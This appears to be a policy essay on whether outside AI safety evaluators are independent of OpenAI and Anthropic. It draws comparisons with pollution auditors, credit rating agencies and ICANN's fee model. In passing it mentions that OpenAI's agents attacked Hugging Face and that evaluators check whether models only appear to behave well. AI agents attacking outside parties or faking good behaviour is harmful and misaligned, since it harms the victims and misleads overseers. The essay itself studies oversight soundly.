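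- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models, depends on the two agreeing a scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two also intend to hold a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and information on how test results affect release decisions.
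- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, to help monitor and debug them.

These projects may well produce useful results, and they are much larger than OpenAI's previous exercise of this kind. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated at its offices for a total of six days. That is at most 18 working days between them. Apollo's six people will spend about 500 working days if they work full time for four months.

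But OpenAI had a large say in what the assessors will examine. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check whether a developer did its own tests properly, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders use different methods. Transluce's first project is confirmatory. If OpenAI had not tested for some kind of bad behaviour, Transluce could point out the gap, but six weeks would leave little time to find out whether models behave that way. METR has more freedom to look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

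None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. An assessor could report that a model behaved well in every test while nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company had skipped a safety review it had promised.

OpenAI also controls much of the assessors' contact with staff. In many cases it approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses the employees the team can speak to, according to Mother Jones. Apollo has a list of approved employees. If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a safety failure therefore couldn't tell Apollo in confidence.

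Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors has access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, so they will mostly see documents that OpenAI gives them and might miss a casual message in which an engineer admits that a test didn't work.

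Employees may be nervous about talking anyway. Weeks before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals will probably make other employees hesitate to volunteer bad news. Balesni added that in his last week he had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more.

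OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a way to get a statement from OpenAI about something they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. All of this may be true, but an assessor that has to ask permission to interview an employee doesn't have operational independence, even if OpenAI always says yes.

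Apollo's right to publish is stronger than its right to investigate. It will publish two reports and include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company an advantage when the only evidence is what somebody said.

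Transluce won't be able to share results about internal-only models with the public. This is a serious restriction, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

METR's policy rules out payment from OpenAI. Whether OpenAI pays the other three, and on what terms, is unclear, so outsiders cannot properly apply the financial test to them. The test matters most for Goodfire. The Information, cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its investors would still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might make another offer. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work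 for OpenAI.

### Donors, shared boards and former employees

The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations, responded to the new arrangements with an open letter on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work. Among other things, the letter demands that frontier companies rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". The forum has an interest in what counts as independent, because its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which has an agreement with OpenAI.

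Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher sceptical of the letter, argues that many of the forum's members aren't independent. He traced their funders, board members and staff, and found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators. Much of this money comes from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has given heavily to AI safety. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, and the chief executive of Guidelight, another organisation he examines, has worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI safety.

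Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and charities linked to them funded their inspectors. Putting a charity between the company and the evaluator wouldn't satisfy most people. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the public will judge the whole structure rather than individual intentions.

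His map of connections doesn't show that any of them changed a finding. He also used AI extensively to make the map and asks readers to report errors. But he gives good reason to doubt that refusing developers' money is enough to make an evaluator independent. The study of system cards found that outside evaluators draw on a small set of funders, so two that approve the same model may share a donor.

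Donors and developers usually want different things, which is the best answer to Bak-Coleman. An oil company that funded its own inspectors would presumably want fewer unfavourable reports. A donor who gives to METR out of fear of AI wants more scrutiny, and gains nothing if METR wrongly declares a model safe. Such a donor is more likely to push evaluators to exaggerate the danger, or to study rogue AI and neglect ordinary harms like discrimination. Leniency is the more worrying bias, because developers have the knowledge and the motive to challenge exaggerated findings, while nobody has a comparable motive to challenge findings that are too favourable to developers.

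This answer fails for donors with large stakes in AI companies. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of a developer's shares and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. If a critical report pushed the share price down by 2%, the donor would lose $20 million, twice the annual gift. Moving the shares into a charitable fund only partly solves this. The donor no longer gets richer when the price rises, but the fund has more to give away, and a charity can care about that just as much. An evaluator could refuse such gifts, or at least publish its donors' stakes next to its findings.

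Banning former AI company employees would be a mistake. Few people can read a developer's training records or notice when a model only appears to behave well, and many of them learned how at an AI company. An evaluator that refused to hire any of them would be more independent but would miss more problems. It can require new staff to sell their shares and keep them off reviews of their former employer for a few years. Shared board members are harder to justify, because overseeing a nonprofit's budget and management doesn't require such rare skills.

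METR's record also counts in its favour. It has published embarrassing findings about OpenAI, including the report on the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to believe that its connections have silenced it. But you can't tell from a good record what an evaluator chose not to investigate, and Bak-Coleman is right that people who have never heard of METR will judge it partly by who funds it. Licence fees would free an institution from these donors but make it depend on the developers.

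### The contracts compared

METR appears twice in the table below. Its donors, leaders and policies are the same in both rows, but its terms at Anthropic are much broader than its terms at OpenAI. A company therefore can't prove that an assessment is independent just by naming a respected evaluator. The last column is a judgement about how an informed outsider would probably react.

| Contract | Legal | Financial | Operational | Editorial | Perceived |
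|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Passes | Passes for Accenture, doubtful for Faculty | Broad on paper, details unsettled | Weaker rights than METR as of October | Weak, because of the commercial ties |
| Anthropic and METR | Passes | Passes, apart from free tokens and office space | Mostly passes, with some information off limits | Mostly passes, with narrow redactions | Fairly strong, but critics question its donors |
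| OpenAI and Apollo | Passes for its leaders | Payment unclear | Fails: four agreed claims and approved staff | Partly passes, with limits on using interviews | Mixed, because OpenAI controls contact with staff |
| OpenAI and METR | Passes | Passes, apart from free tokens | Free to choose, but only within one training run | Terms unclear | Fairly strong, but for a narrow assessment |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Passes for its leaders | Payment unclear | Mostly fails: limited to OpenAI's own tests | Fails for internal-only models | Mixed, because the public won't see some results |
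| OpenAI and Goodfire | Passes while it stays unsold | Payment unclear | Doubtful: mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Will publish findings, terms unclear | Weak, because it resembles contract work |

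## Does payment by the overseen company bias the overseer?

Anthropic pays Accenture and doesn't pay METR, but the difference matters only if payment changes what an evaluator reports. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for AI. Researchers have measured it for pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and inspectors of supplier factories, and most found that overseers go easier on the companies that pay them. The size of the bias and the quality of the evidence vary a lot.

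### What counts as capture

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees over the public's. In the classic account, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler had in mind established companies that use strict rules to keep out new competitors. An AI safety institution that depends on fees from developers is more likely to fail by asking too little of them instead.

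In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues call a policy outcome capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. This definition excludes bad rules that officials wrote without industry's help and lobbying that leads to good rules.

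The same distinctions apply to an evaluator. Suppose its report leaves out a test in which a model helped a user plan a cyberattack. There are several possible explanations:

- The developer secretly paid the evaluator to leave the test out, which is bribery.
- The evaluator wrongly believed that the test was faulty, which is an honest error.
- The developer pointed out a real fault, and the evaluator checked and agreed, which is legitimate consultation.
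- The evaluator believed the result but feared that publishing it would cost it next year's contract, which is capture.

Readers of an evaluator's report can't tell an honest error from a biased one, because they never see the test. But honest errors should sometimes favour the developer and sometimes hurt it. If an evaluator's errors nearly always favour the developer that pays it, chance is a poor explanation. The best studies therefore compare a large number of reports with an independent measure of the truth.

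Capture can involve bribery but doesn't require it. Ball argues that government regulators, too, can end up serving the industry without anyone being corrupt. Wei and colleagues list bribes among the possible mechanisms of capture, but set them aside as less relevant to the United States.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a much broader view of capture, listing 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, bribery, sponsoring research and exaggerating what AI can do. The researchers found 249 instances in 100 news articles. That count doesn't measure how much capture there is, and they don't claim that it does. It includes lobbying whether or not the company gets what it wants.

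The numbers also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Experts had collected 25 articles about capture, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers, they identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had no mechanism in common. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it can't show that a particular overseer has become lenient.

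Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. Some of that influence doesn't involve payment. One expert thought AI auditors were probably absorbing industry's views just by attending the same events. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing where former officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

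An AI safety institution will face the same mixture, because developers know more about their models than anyone else. It can't refuse to listen to them, but it could publish a list of the changes each developer requested and its reasons for accepting them.

### How payment could soften a report

The argument that payment leads to capture has four premises:

1. The overseer needs the payers' money.
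2. A payer can withdraw the money or hire someone else.
3. Payers do this after unfavourable findings.
4. The overseer's staff foresee this and soften their reports.

If all four premises are true, a developer can influence its overseer without ever making a threat, and an investigator who read every email between them might find nothing improper. But each premise has exceptions.

An overseer doesn't need to please a developer for money it already has. If a developer paid ten years of fees in advance with no right to a refund, a harsh report in the second year would cost the overseer nothing for years. The overseer might still become more lenient as renewal approached. Few companies would agree to such terms, since a safety tool could be obsolete within three years.

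A payer may also have no rival overseer to turn to. If buyers recognise only one certification mark, a developer that leaves the institution has to sell without it. This protects the institution only as long as the mark is valuable, because a developer that could manage without it can still threaten to leave.

Punishing an overseer for an unfavourable report can damage the payer's reputation. METR published an embarrassing report on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with it in November. Ending the relationship would have looked bad. But OpenAI agreed to a narrower assessment than METR had proposed, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the report was a reason. A company can also avoid appearing to punish an overseer by waiting for the contract to expire and then saying that it wants a cheaper or faster service.

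Professional norms are the main reason to doubt that staff will soften their reports. Many auditors would refuse to falsify a result even if it meant losing a client. But norms probably work best against outright lies. Evaluators also decide how long to search for a flaw, whether to call it serious and how prominently to report it. They can favour the client in each choice without feeling dishonest.

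The overseer also has a reputation to protect. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, describes the argument that a rating agency's business depends so much on investors' trust that no single fee is worth risking that trust.

This argument works better for some overseers than for others. Suppose an overseer has n clients that all pay the same fee. A harsh report costs it the client concerned. A lenient one costs it all n clients if someone exposes it, which happens with probability p. On cost alone, honesty is the better choice when

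np ≥ 1

For reputation to protect an overseer with six clients against bias, the chance of exposure must be at least one in six, or about 17%. With only one developer as a client, exposure must be certain, so reputation gives very little protection. Delay weakens the protection too, and a dangerous flaw in an AI model could easily go unnoticed for ten years. If exposure took that long and the overseer discounted future income at 10% a year, the required chance with six clients would rise to about 43%.

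The calculation also assumes that the other clients want an honest overseer. If they all prefer a lenient one, a reputation for leniency brings in business.

### Auditors who inspect factories

The strongest evidence on payment comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

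Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the regulator. To limit conflicts of interest, the court that created the system allowed an audit team to take on at most 15 plants a year and a firm to audit the same plant for only three years in a row. Auditors that filed false reports could lose their certification.

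These safeguards failed. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed several things for the rest:

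- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as being within the legal limit. Misreporting was especially bad for soot and dust, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit but repeat measurements found 59% over. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would appear legal but not suspiciously low. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

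Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants in the experiment's new system. This is strong evidence against relying on professional norms, since the same firms behaved differently under different terms. It also gives some reason for optimism, because better incentives in Gujarat largely overcame whatever bias the auditors had, even though psychological research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

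The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. Plant operators had good reason to take an honest report seriously, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. AI developers have less to fear from a bad evaluation under a voluntary agreement.

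The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't tell how much of the 80% fall in false reports came from changing who pays. The new fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, so auditors could afford to do the work, and the repeat measurements made cheating riskier.

Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced one another. Repeat measurements do little if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and a plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the results. Fixing the fee in advance also stopped auditors from demanding more money for a clean report. An AI safety institution with no rivals could be tempted to make the same demand of developers.

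Pollution is much easier to check than AI safety. A second engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and take a comparable reading. If two teams test a model and only one finds dangerous behaviour, the other may have been biased or less skilled. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, while very few organisations can do METR's kind of work. But METR publishes its findings under its own name and has a public reputation to lose, whereas the Gujarat auditors wrote mainly for a regulator that barely read their reports. AI evaluators may well be less biased than those auditors were.

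Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

This study wasn't an experiment, and suppliers that pay for their own audits might have better factories. But the findings suggest an overseer can become lenient for reasons unrelated to money. Even METR might miss more problems at Anthropic if it kept sending the same six people.

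### Bond ratings when the issuer pays

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay them. Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its rival S&P charged investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

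S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. The average issuer saved roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds that gave S&P a larger conflict of interest, because they probably brought in higher fees or their issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

But when companies pay for their own ratings, higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that a company is more willing to share private information with a rating agency it has a contract with. After Moody's and S&P began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults than agencies that still charged investors. Companies they rated more optimistically also tended to earn higher profits later. On this view, S&P's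 earlier ratings were too harsh because it had too little information.

Both explanations could be partly right. Payment can give an agency better information and also a motive to inflate its ratings, so the same contract could make ratings more informative on average and still bias the most lucrative ones. The increase was concentrated among bonds with more money at stake, which looks like the effect of a conflict of interest, although companies that paid higher fees may also have shared more information.

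The information argument is weaker for AI because a developer can give an evaluator access without paying it. By October 2026, Anthropic had given METR more access than it had given Accenture.

Duflo and colleagues summarise studies of more recent ratings, which fit the conflict of interest explanation well. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged issuers had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the size of their disagreement predicted future downgrades.

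Ratings can also be biased when investors, rather than the rated company, pay for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which the client's investment position biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An AI evaluator working for an insurer might similarly exaggerate a risk to help the insurer justify a higher premium.

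### More agencies and higher ratings

A company can more credibly threaten to leave its overseer when it has more overseers to choose from. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Their ratings also tracked the market's view of risk less closely and predicted default less accurately. Better information can't explain the higher ratings, because it should have improved the predictions.

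In an earlier draft, *Reputation and competition* (Becker and Milbourn, 2009) offered the explanation that agencies protect their reputations more carefully when new rivals can't easily enter the market. An agency with a secure position can expect to profit from its reputation for decades, while one that is losing customers has more reason to care about this year's fees.

However, Fitch didn't grow at random, and it may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have changed anyway. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the same market and weighed this explanation against the view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings. The American evidence remains ambiguous.

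International evidence gives Becker and Milbourn some support. HKUST (2023) summarises a study that found stricter ratings where the global agencies had more market power. American regulators officially recognised JCR, a Japanese rating agency, which weakened S&P's position in Japan. S&P's ratings of Japanese companies then rose compared with its ratings elsewhere.

The results for government debt are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained it. DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient to win business. Established agencies may therefore respond to a lenient newcomer by becoming stricter, perhaps to protect their reputations. The study also suggests that pressure from regulators makes agencies less inclined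 to inflate ratings to gain market share.

The people who use ratings don't always demand accurate ones. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Issuers want high ratings, and investors who already own a bond don't want an agency to downgrade it. Similarly, a bank that has built its customer service around one AI model might not want a bad safety report on that model.

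### Scholl and Freedman on competing AI auditors

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, favours a system like Ball's, in which the government licenses private verifiers. He argues that if the government sets the standards these verifiers apply, factual questions about a model's safety can stay separate from political arguments about what to require. Competition between verifiers is supposed to improve the science of measuring safety.

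Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks payment by the overseen company would repeat the mistakes of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans. If one agency refused to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened the agencies' survival.

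Scholl finds similar problems in accounting. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the Enron scandal, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The problem may be even worse for AI, because a government that closed one of three qualified verifiers would have trouble replacing it.

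He also doubts that buyers would insist on strict verifiers. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because they could lose it in a fire, but much of the harm from AI would fall on people who never bought it. A buyer might even take minimal safety work as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. But Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation, since a verifier with better tests wouldn't win more clients. He therefore thinks Freedman's supporters have to choose between competition and independence.

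The evidence mostly supports Scholl's worry about shopping around. Plants in Gujarat bought reports for less than an honest audit cost, even though auditors could lose their certification for cheating. The final version of California's SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer could still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency.

The trade-off he draws between competition and independence is less convincing. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random but still gave them a reason to improve by paying the more accurate ones more. AI verifiers could compete for bonuses or a larger share of assignments by finding flaws that others missed. Someone would have to judge their accuracy, which is feasible for flaws that another team can reproduce but much harder for rare disasters.

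The finding that regulatory pressure reduced the inflation of government debt ratings also gives Freedman's view some support. If a government were willing to revoke a verifier's licence, leniency would be riskier for verifiers than it was for rating agencies before 2008. But Scholl points out that those agencies had government approval too, and it didn't make them careful. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the government would check verifiers' work early enough to identify bad ones before an accident happened.

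### When safety work reduces the fee

Even if no developer threatens to leave, a revenue fee gives the institution a financial interest in fast releases, as the earlier example of a three-month delay showed. A delay can cost it a large part of its budget. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year and pays the institution 0.1% of that, or $60 million. If the institution finds a serious flaw and, for six months, holds back products that bring in half the developer's revenue, the developer loses $15 billion in sales and the institution loses $15 million, a quarter of its annual fee.

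A contract that stops the developer from leaving wouldn't prevent this loss, because the developer would still pay the agreed percentage. Paying through a central pool wouldn't prevent it either if the pool's size depended on revenue. Averaging the fee over five years would make the loss easier to budget for, at $3 million a year, but the total would still be $15 million.

The institution would also lose money in an accident, so it has some financial reason to be careful. Suppose releasing the flawed products carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would shut the developer down for two years. The shutdown would cost the institution $120 million in fees, so the expected loss is $1.2 million, far less than the $15 million it would lose by delaying the release. The chance of disaster would have to reach 12.5% before the delay paid for itself.

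A 1% chance of a disaster that might kill thousands of people could easily justify a six-month delay. Customers would also lose something by waiting for the products, and a sensible decision would weigh both harms, but neither appears in the institution's accounts.

Rules that apply to the whole industry create the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose developers earn $200 billion this year and would earn $400 billion next year, but a new safety rule would limit that to $300 billion. If the institution receives 0.1% of those earnings, its income would rise from $200 million to $300 million with the rule, or to $400 million without it. Its managers might find the rule easy to accept if they had budgeted cautiously, but if they had already hired people expecting income to double, they would have to cut a quarter of their planned spending.

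A fee based on developers' capital spending would give the institution an especially strong financial reason not to recommend a pause in building data centres. Developers would still earn revenue from existing products during a pause, but their capital spending, and with it the institution's fee income, could fall close to zero. The institution would then have to lay off many of its evaluators just when developers had agreed to give them more time.

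## Standards bodies and the internet naming system

Several private rule-makers have been funded for decades by the companies that follow their rules. ICANN, a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, collects nearly all its income from the companies that sell those names. Many standards bodies sell copies of their standards, and the bodies that write accounting rules have tried funding themselves through gifts, sales and compulsory charges. ICANN comes closest to the licence-fee model because it governs by contract and can't pass laws.

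### ICANN's chain of contracts

Every web address ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .org. A master file called the root zone lists these domains and where computers can look up the names within each one. ICANN, which decides what goes into that file, was founded in 1998 to take over the job from the US government, which ended its formal oversight in 2016.

Three layers of contract connect ICANN to someone who buys a web address:

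1. ICANN signs an agreement with a registry, the organisation that runs a top-level domain. Verisign runs .com, and a nonprofit called Public Interest Registry (PIR) runs .org.
2. ICANN also accredits registrars, such as GoDaddy and Namecheap, which sell names to the public. A registrar needs a further contract with each registry whose names it sells.
3. The customer signs an agreement with the registrar.

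ICANN's rules apply to registrars' customers even though ICANN has no contract with them. A flow-down clause requires registrars to make every customer accept a procedure for trademark disputes. If somebody registers a name that imitates a bank's, the bank can complain to an arbitrator without going to court first, and the registrar has to transfer the name if the bank wins.

ICANN also checks that registries meet their obligations. CADE's *ICANN releases January 2026 audit report on gTLD registry compliance* describes a year-long audit of 21 top-level domains, including their newer duties to deal with domain name abuse.

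### What ICANN charges

ICANN (2025) set the following standard rates in its budget for the year to June 2026:

| Who pays | Fee | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Fixed fee | $6,437.50 a quarter |
| Registry | Fee per transaction | $0.2575 |
| Registrar | Accreditation fee | $4,000 a year |
| Registrar | Fee per transaction | $0.20 |
| Most registrars, jointly | Variable fee | $3.8 million a year in total |

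A transaction is usually one year's registration or renewal of a name, so each name brings ICANN about 46 cents a year, whatever the customer pays for it. ICANN took in $127 million in the nine months to March 2026, 69% of it from transaction fees (ICANN, 2026). BTW Media's *ICANN's budget dependence on domain names* puts the operating budget for the following year at $165.1 million, about 20 times what METR spent in 2024, with 98.1% of it from registries and registrars.

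A fee fixed in dollars loses value through inflation. ICANN's income stayed at $150 million in both 2023 and 2024 while its costs rose, so it cut staff in May 2024 and froze pay. It then raised registry fees by 3% and ended a 10% discount that registrars had received since 2010. ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026) forecast income of $169 million to $172 million for the year to June 2026, compared with a budget of $150 million. The fee increases account for only about $6 million of that income, and ICANN attributes most of the income above budget to people registering more names than it had expected.

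ICANN can raise its standard registry fees with inflation, but registrars vote on their own fees. According to NicNames' *ICANN Registrars Approve FY26 Registrar-Level Fees Following Majority Vote* (2025), a change needs a majority of the votes cast, and those votes must represent at least half of the registrar fees paid in the previous year. Only 99 of 2,447 eligible registrars voted on the 2026 fees, which they approved.

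The same voting rule would be dangerous for an AI institution with only a few payers. In the earlier worked budget, Amazon and Alphabet pay 74% of the fees, so together they could block any increase. ICANN's payers have to share their influence, because the annual budget takes effect only if the Empowered Community, which represents governments, internet users and other groups as well as the industry, raises no petition against it.

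Charging by the name also gives ICANN a financial reason to want more names, including ones used for abuse. If criminals registered 10 million names a year for phishing, a rule that stopped them would cost ICANN about $4.6 million a year in fees. ICANN's newer contracts include duties to address abuse, which suggests that this incentive hasn't stopped it from acting, though it might have acted sooner or more strictly with a different fee.

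New top-level domains create a similar incentive, and ICANN decides whether to allow them. It opened a new round of applications in April 2026 and planned for 2,000. If half of those led to new registries, the registries' fixed fees alone would bring in almost $26 million a year.

### Verisign and the cost of leaving

Verisign is ICANN's largest payer. In one year, 3,207 companies paid ICANN $141 million, and eight of them paid more than half of it, according to Domain Incite's *These eight companies account for more than half of ICANN’s revenue*. Verisign and GoDaddy together paid more than $56 million, or about 40%.

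On these figures, ICANN seems about as dependent on these two companies as the invented institution is on Amazon. But if Verisign gave up .com, ICANN would look for another operator, which would owe fees on the same names. Amazon's fee depends on Amazon's own spending, so that income would disappear if Amazon left.

Leaving ICANN would also cost Verisign most of its income. TheDomains' *Verisign Reports Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports revenue of $425 million and operating income of $285 million for the fourth quarter of 2025. At that rate, Verisign's operating income is more than $1.1 billion a year, mostly from .com. Verisign could set up .com in a rival naming system, but hardly any computers would look for it there. The limit on fees described earlier, the cost of refusing the contract, is therefore over $1 billion a year for Verisign. The fees it pays are far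 smaller, since all registries together paid ICANN only $51 million in transaction fees in the nine months to March 2026. ICANN could charge far more before Verisign had a financial reason to leave.

ICANN also has a reserve fund, which held $222 million in April 2026. If ICANN lost a third of its income, or about $55 million a year, the reserve could fill the gap for four years. In May 2026, after members of the public worried that the fund might grow too large, ICANN's board set a target of 16 months' expenses and a maximum of 21.

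ICANN would find it very hard to use its power against Verisign. The .com contract gives Verisign a presumptive right to renew, so ICANN can't simply hand the domain to a company that promises stricter rules. Verisign also publishes the root zone file on ICANN's behalf, and the US government has its own agreement with Verisign that limits .com prices. ICANN can therefore be fairly sure Verisign will keep paying, but can't easily threaten to replace it.

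In 2020 Verisign also agreed to give ICANN $4 million a year for internet security work, on top of its normal fees. The agreement came alongside a contract change that let Verisign raise .com prices. The payment was under 3% of ICANN's budget and ended in December 2025, but an optional payment from a company renegotiating its contract invites suspicion, even if the money goes to a good cause. An AI institution should refuse gifts from its licensees, especially during negotiations.

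### Price caps and the sale of .org

The best test of ICANN's independence involved .org, which many charities use. Until 2019, PIR could raise the price of a .org name by at most 10% a year (Murphy, 2025, *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*). ICANN removed the cap when it renewed PIR's contract for ten years. BTW Media counts more than 3,200 public comments on the change, most of them opposed. The new contract kept some weaker protections, such as advance notice of price rises and the same renewal price for everyone.

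The old cap was already loose, since ten increases of 10% would have raised the price to about 2.6 times its starting level. But a charity that has used the same address for 20 years can't easily change it, so an owner with no cap could raise prices sharply without losing many customers.

In November 2019 the Internet Society, the nonprofit that owns PIR, announced plans to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.13 billion. With 10.5 million .org names, each extra dollar on the annual price would bring the owner about $10.5 million a year. Critics suspected that ICANN had removed the price cap, which protected the public, just in time to benefit a private buyer. The timing made the charge of capture plausible, although it doesn't prove that ICANN knew about the sale when it removed the cap.

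ICANN had little direct financial reason to favour PIR. PIR paid ICANN transaction fees of 25 cents a name, or about $2.6 million a year, which was less than 2% of ICANN's income. A higher .org price wouldn't have increased those fees and, if anything, would have reduced them slightly by discouraging registrations.

Fees are not the only possible cause of capture. ICANN's staff negotiated the .org contract privately with the Public Interest Registry, while the people who would pay the higher prices could only submit comments. Staff who deal with registries every week might come to share the registries' view of a reasonable contract.

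ICANN defended the change as a move to its standard registry contract, which has no price controls. When the registrar Namecheap later brought an arbitration case, ICANN (2022) relied on an analysis by the economist Dennis Carlton to argue that the change hadn't harmed Namecheap and was unlikely to. A charity could reasonably answer that an owner may wait years before using its power to raise prices.

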